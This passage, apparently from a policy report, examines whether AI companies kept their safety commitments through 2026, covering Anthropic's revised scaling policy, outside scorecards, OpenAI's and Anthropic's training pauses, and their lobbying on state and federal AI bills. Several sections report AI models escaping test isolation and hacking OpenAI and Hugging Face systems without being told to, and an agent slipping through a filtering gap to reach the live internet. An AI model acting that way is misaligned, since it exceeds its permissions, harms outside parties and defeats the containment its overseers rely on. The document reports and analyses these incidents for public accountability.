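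Anthropic had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by models of this kind, and it did so for Opus 4.6. But it withdrew another promise that might soon have constrained its research.

Anthropic redefined the threshold again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. The second test compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, so an outside group's estimate in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before doesn't by itself show that the test has been met. Anthropic decides whether its models have met it.

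### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic must still delay. Most of these cases involve models that meet the high threshold for automating research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
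| All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make strong arguments for safety | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in the situation it said it was preparing for. A large lead is also unlikely, because its rivals are usually within a few months of it. The second row applies only if every competitor is careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from its duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

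Still, the appendix gives rivals a reason to make their safety measures visible, since Anthropic would then have to match them. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals did would not give them that reason. The arrangement could work well if the leading labs could inspect one another, but they mostly can't.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its pledge was binding and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. Axios wrote more mildly, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the company had "dialed back that language in February".

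Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, or drop the pledge openly and explain why. They preferred the last because they valued honesty about constraints over a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

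They also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps government action. A risk report that admits unacceptable danger and justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

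The accusation that Anthropic broke a promise is fair given the impression the company gave, but the policy's text had always allowed revisions and had included an explicit exception for competitors' behaviour since 2024. Still, a pledge to stop gives little assurance if the company can revise it and does so when stopping becomes likely. Anthropic announced no pause under the policy in the 29 months before the revision, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept the original pledge.

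Companies have done better at keeping smaller promises. By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals on its new roadmap, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its safeguards. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, which commits it to little.

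### How outsiders scored the companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as outside testing, security and research. Nine more companies joined later. None of the commitments required anyone to slow down, but the companies' record on them shows how well they keep promises that nobody can enforce.

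In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

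Those scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero. That is a serious limitation for security, where secrecy has legitimate uses, but less of an excuse for a company that promised to publish information and didn't. No one outside the companies can tell how many of the zeros were broken promises.

The commitments that governments and companies announced in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic.

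Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its own compliance, which cited the framework it had released in December 2023 and said it "remains committed" to its promises. Outside reviewers were more critical of the companies' frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored all 12 in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear threshold for pausing development, even though such thresholds were a major part of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

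A low score on those criteria doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds and methods. Aviation's standards may also be too demanding for a technology this new. But Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its threshold, with no exception for careless competitors. In the revision, Anthropic would no longer commit to that unilaterally.

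Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published independent experts' grades for eight AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so it was hardly neutral, but the experts' low marks are consistent with the other studies.

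The frameworks have nevertheless had effects that the companies may not have intended. Williams and Freund note that legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them when writing rules for frontier AI. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, alongside its voluntary one. If a government has copied a company's voluntary promise into law, that promise can therefore remain in force after the company loses enthusiasm for it.

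### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

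OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored these abilities under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI described these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause had ended, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

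A new model called Astra gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

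OpenAI's halt over Astra may be the best example so far of an AI company acting on a threshold it had set in advance. OpenAI had no obligation to tell anyone that Astra might be Critical, and it said so before it was sure. But the halt was partial and fairly short. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and described the safeguards for a release (*Path to Astra*). By 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement, Astra was on the market. OpenAI itself had written the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough.

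The next failure came on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not access the live internet. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached a human reviewer three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI permanently abandoned the run.

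OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. Work resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation were still an aspiration.

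The pauses led to lasting changes. In August, OpenAI's staff had up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was a false alarm before they had to stop the activity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company trained its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff still have to recognise the problem before they give the order, and they rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to what the model is trying to do.

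### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim was bold because every major AI lab had recently reported cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic itself disclosed several that summer in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, after a partner had misconfigured the test environment.

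In November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until January. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that the company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and tighten security for the model's weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models but kept its existing models available, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

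Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe might have paused as OpenAI did, but it would have less reason to delay a model when nothing had gone wrong. If Anthropic's delay happened as Amodei described, it is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that concern about future models can change a builder's plans.

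In its February revision, Anthropic declined to commit on its own to the strongest protection for model weights, partly because it feared falling behind. Yet nine months later, with no binding pledge requiring it, the company accepted a six-week delay to improve that protection. Perhaps the danger had become more obvious, or perhaps a short delay was easier to accept when the company could choose its date and length.

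### How much did the delays cost?

The sacrifices of 2026 vary greatly in size and in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Sacrifice | Size | Main evidence | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI's account | Anthropic saw no need for one |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of most work on its most capable models | OpenAI's account | No joint pause |
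| OpenAI's extra monitoring | About 20 per cent more computing power for monitored work | OpenAI's estimate | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic's account | Too recent to tell |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | More than 100 people | Anthropic's account | Too recent to tell |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models in research | 14 days for each frontier model | Anthropic's promise | Too recent to tell |
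| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and control | The evaluators' own reports | OpenAI followed |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 46 per cent of a three-month lead, but only 12 per cent of a 12-month lead, which he gave as the upper end of the usual gap with Chinese models. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, just over a quarter of a three-month lead. Delays of this size matter, because a company that lost six weeks every few months would soon stop being the leader.

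The true cost is probably lower, however. Researchers can spend a delay improving the data and methods for the next run, so the finished model may arrive less than six weeks late. A company short of computing power can also use some of the paused run's chips to serve paying customers. In September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

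OpenAI's monitoring may slow the company down more than either of its pauses. If computing power were the only constraint, a 20 per cent overhead would slow the monitored work by a sixth, equivalent to losing almost nine weeks a year. The actual loss could be much smaller, because OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot and other things also limit the speed of research. But the overhead is ongoing, and it attracted far less attention than two weeks without training.

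Anthropic's 14-day wait is likely to cost less than it appears. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, Lotz reported. Work continues in the meantime with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, Anthropic loses

14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

The wait would therefore set the company back just over two days for a model that speeds up research by 20 per cent, and seven days for one that doubles the speed. It is sensible that the lost time grows with the danger of recursive self-improvement, but it can never exceed two weeks per model. The wait may be useful mainly because it gives people time to find problems before they build on the new model.

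The timing of Anthropic's announcement also affects how costly it was. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had made its stock market debut 11 days earlier, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Announcing a delay before the sale might have reduced what investors would pay. By the time of the announcement, the company already had the money, though the news could still hurt the share price and the wealth of the executives who made the decision.

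### Who can check, and who followed

Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for these delays. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and be moving on to the next stage as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake delay. That is plausible, since many of Anthropic's staff care about safety and several have criticised the company in public. But an employee could more easily expose a secret training run than prove that the company had never planned to start one in November.

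Embedded evaluators could better judge whether the delay was real if they could see training schedules and the use of computing power. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karpf's doubts about their independence still apply, because they are there at Anthropic's invitation. But Anthropic took a real risk, because it would be awkward to remove evaluators who had just criticised it.

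This is also the clearest case of a rival doing the same. Altman had promised to copy Amodei's proposal, and in November, within about two months of it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by stopping a training run, so this step is easier to copy.

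The pauses themselves did not spread in the same way. Siddiqui reported that in September Altman told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. The White House accord followed that month, but OpenAI and Anthropic still paused at different times, for different reasons and for as long as each chose. 北京商报 reported, without giving a source, that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after its own summer incidents. Even if that is right, neither company made its pause depend on the other's, and each could have used the other's delay to catch up.

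Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The same could be said of OpenAI, which underfunded a safety team in 2023 and stopped its most important training in 2026. Both companies have accepted delays of weeks, but neither has yet lost its position as a leading developer by keeping a promise, and no outside body could have made either do so.

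## Do builders support binding rules when they are on offer?

Any company can call for regulation when there is no bill to support. Once legislators write one, the company has to support it, oppose it or stay quiet. Its choice is most revealing when the bill would require it to do more than it already does and would also bind its rivals.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont took more than 13 years to act on a promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Later that year DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, told Congress that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

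But DuPont kept the right to judge the evidence, and for years it found it too weak. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses in 1980, DuPont helped found an industry alliance to oppose them. It also cut back its research into substitutes after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules unlikely.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve production by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. When three senators reminded the company of its old promise, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven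 days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Lyon attributes DuPont's support to its lead over rivals in developing substitutes, but this fits 1988 better than 1986, when the company had only just restarted its research. DuPont may have changed its position in 1986 because it feared a purely American rule. American producers had lost most of their aerosol business in 1978 while European competitors kept theirs, and an environmental group had sued the EPA to force further regulation. If DuPont expected limits at home, it had good reason to want a treaty that bound the Europeans too. New science best explains the final step, because DuPont reversed itself within three weeks of Heckert's letter.

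DuPont's example is partly encouraging, because the company fought controls on CFCs for years and then helped make them global. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while AI is the only business OpenAI and Anthropic have.

### Bills in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

Sam Altman made the best-known request for AI regulation on 16 May 2023. He asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a company's licence if it broke safety standards. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In June TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft law. The company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category that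 carries heavy legal duties.

That lobbying came before Altman's first testimony, so it doesn't show that he went back on his word. He could also have wanted licences for a few very powerful future models and lighter rules for the models of 2022 without contradicting himself. His May 2025 testimony is harder to reconcile with the first. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be, Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

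The first serious test in the United States was California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from Congress, which had no comparable bill close to passing. Anthropic asked for amendments to remove a proposed new regulator and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

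California's next attempt, SB 53, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The company already published a safety policy, so the law changed little for it, though it can no longer stop publishing one when it likes. A $1 million fine is also only about 0.001 per cent of what Anthropic later raised by selling shares.

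The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic took no official position at the time, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's SB 53. The new version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law when she signed it in December. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. That description fits the final law, but Anthropic did not campaign for the stricter version.

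Companies also had to take a position on pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, but Congress had no national safety standard to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

| Company | Bill or rule | Position |
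|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code of practice for complying with the Act in 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act | Welcomed the weakened version |
| OpenAI | Pre-emption | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025 |
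| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed it |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Neutral and somewhat critical at first; welcomed the weakened version |
| Anthropic | Pre-emption | Opposed the ten-year ban and asked for a national transparency standard |
| Google and Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed it |
| Google and Meta | Pre-emption | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to the Financial Times |
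| Meta | EU AI Act | Refused to sign the code of practice |
| xAI | SB 1047 | Musk supported it |

Political donations followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future, a political committee that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also funded. The committee favours a single national framework over state rules, and the first candidate it tried to defeat was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions into its own committees to back candidates friendly to the industry.

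### Asking for the power to stop a model

In June 2026 Amodei asked for much stronger regulation than Anthropic had supported before. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

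Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic to rules it could not revise, but it might also protect the company from arbitrary decisions. US officials were already restricting models that summer with few published rules. After forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June, they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The proposal would limit the government's authority to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism. Like DuPont in 1986, Anthropic may have preferred a predictable rule that applied to every company over unpredictable restrictions on itself.

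The July letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", was more modest. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down, and it proposed no law, limit or date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later.

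Developing those tools would still be useful, because rivals can't agree to slow down if they can't check one another. Prominent people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, but their signatures didn't bind their employers. Less than two months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI's stated position had changed a great deal by then. Huamani reported that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called that September for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety. He wanted common testing, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also backed international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back OpenAI's own models.

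### The accord of 29 September

President Trump offered the companies an agreement without a law. On 29 September 2026 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that reflects his preferred term for AI. Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia all signed. The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

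- **Controls on the models.** Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should also make sure that models don't hack into outside systems.
- **An internal check.** A separate team inside the company should confirm that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external check.** An independent auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
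- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord allows that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

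Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both opposed a slowdown two weeks earlier, were probably able to sign because the accord didn't require one. On the day of the signing, Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, so the accord would still have some value if the companies followed it. But the accord gave nobody the power to penalise a company whose committee ignored such warnings.

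The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a modest promise from a whole industry can badly weaken support for a law. The accord closely fits that description, because its signatories included the heads or founders of most of the leading American developers. But it did not cause the deadlock in Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the signing that negotiations had already stalled.

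### Two proposals in November

Amodei's November essay set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and government help in pacing the frontier. Some of these would change little for Anthropic, which already had embedded evaluators and published risk reports. The speed limit would be stricter than Anthropic's current practice, which is to wait 14 days voluntarily before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen.

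For a model that doubles the speed of research, a company would lose 30 to 45 days of progress under the proposed wait, compared with seven days under Anthropic's own rule. The proposal is good evidence that Amodei would accept a stricter rule than his company's own if its American rivals had to follow it too. It is weaker evidence than support for a bill close to passing, because legislators had not yet put his proposal into a bill.

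In their memo of the same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

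OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity is exact and easy to compute, but it would be a risky basis for a legal limit. It depends on the text, so every company would need to use the same test. Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text, so a more capable system might look less advanced, and a company near the limit would have little reason to correct the mistake.

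Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's founders did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, legislators can't tell how much OpenAI is offering to give up. Hassabis had been more specific about who should check compliance. According to Huamani, he wanted an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business.

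### The case against a law

Sacks objects to Amodei's plan partly because of its cost. He wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed cost of compliance, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. A business that adapts 20 models for different tasks could hardly commission 20 full audits.

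Legislators can largely solve that problem with a threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's June proposal would limit testing to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Sacks's objection is stronger if the rules also cover smaller systems, which some safety advocates want because anyone can download certain models and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers protects competition but leaves that danger in place, so a law may have to distinguish a business's customer-service model from one that can write cyberattacks.

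Huang argues against new laws on the grounds that market forces already push companies towards safety. Customers do avoid products they don't trust, and Zuckerberg added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. These pressures work best when the people harmed are customers or can sue. They work less well when a model harms strangers, and hardly at all if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so even perfect courts would give it too little reason to be careful.

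The Trump administration mainly argues that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, so the delays Amodei proposed are long enough to matter.

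That is a good reason to seek Chinese participation and to keep any delay as short as safety allows. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection slow a company down very little, so it is a poor argument against them. The administration has not always left the industry alone, and it restricted the release of American models in the summer of 2026. In September it also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments may eventually be able to agree on ways to prevent such incidents as well.

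### Where the bills stand

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had many proposals for regulating AI. In June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a framework that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and also override state laws.

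Other senators had their own bills. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, John Kennedy was about to propose an AI "kill switch", and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to schedule a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked a safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

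Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains that the president's opposition was a large part of the problem. In mid-September Vance said that AI companies were begging for regulation (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*), although his own administration was the part of the government best placed to regulate them. Amodei's November proposals were then poorly received outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), and by early December none of the federal bills had become law.

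The companies share the blame for the lack of stronger binding rules before 2026. When politicians in California and New York were willing to consider bills that might have stopped a release or made developers pay for a catastrophe, most of the large builders opposed the bills, sought changes or withheld their support. Governors Newsom and Hochul made the final decisions, but under pressure from the industry. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for mandatory national rules, the main obstacles were the White House and Congress.

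The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could push a bill through despite the White House's reluctance, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If the Senate draft returns, a builder might accept federal power to block its models because it fears what they could do, or because the same bill would free it from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The amendments its lobbyists request should help show which part of the bill it wants.
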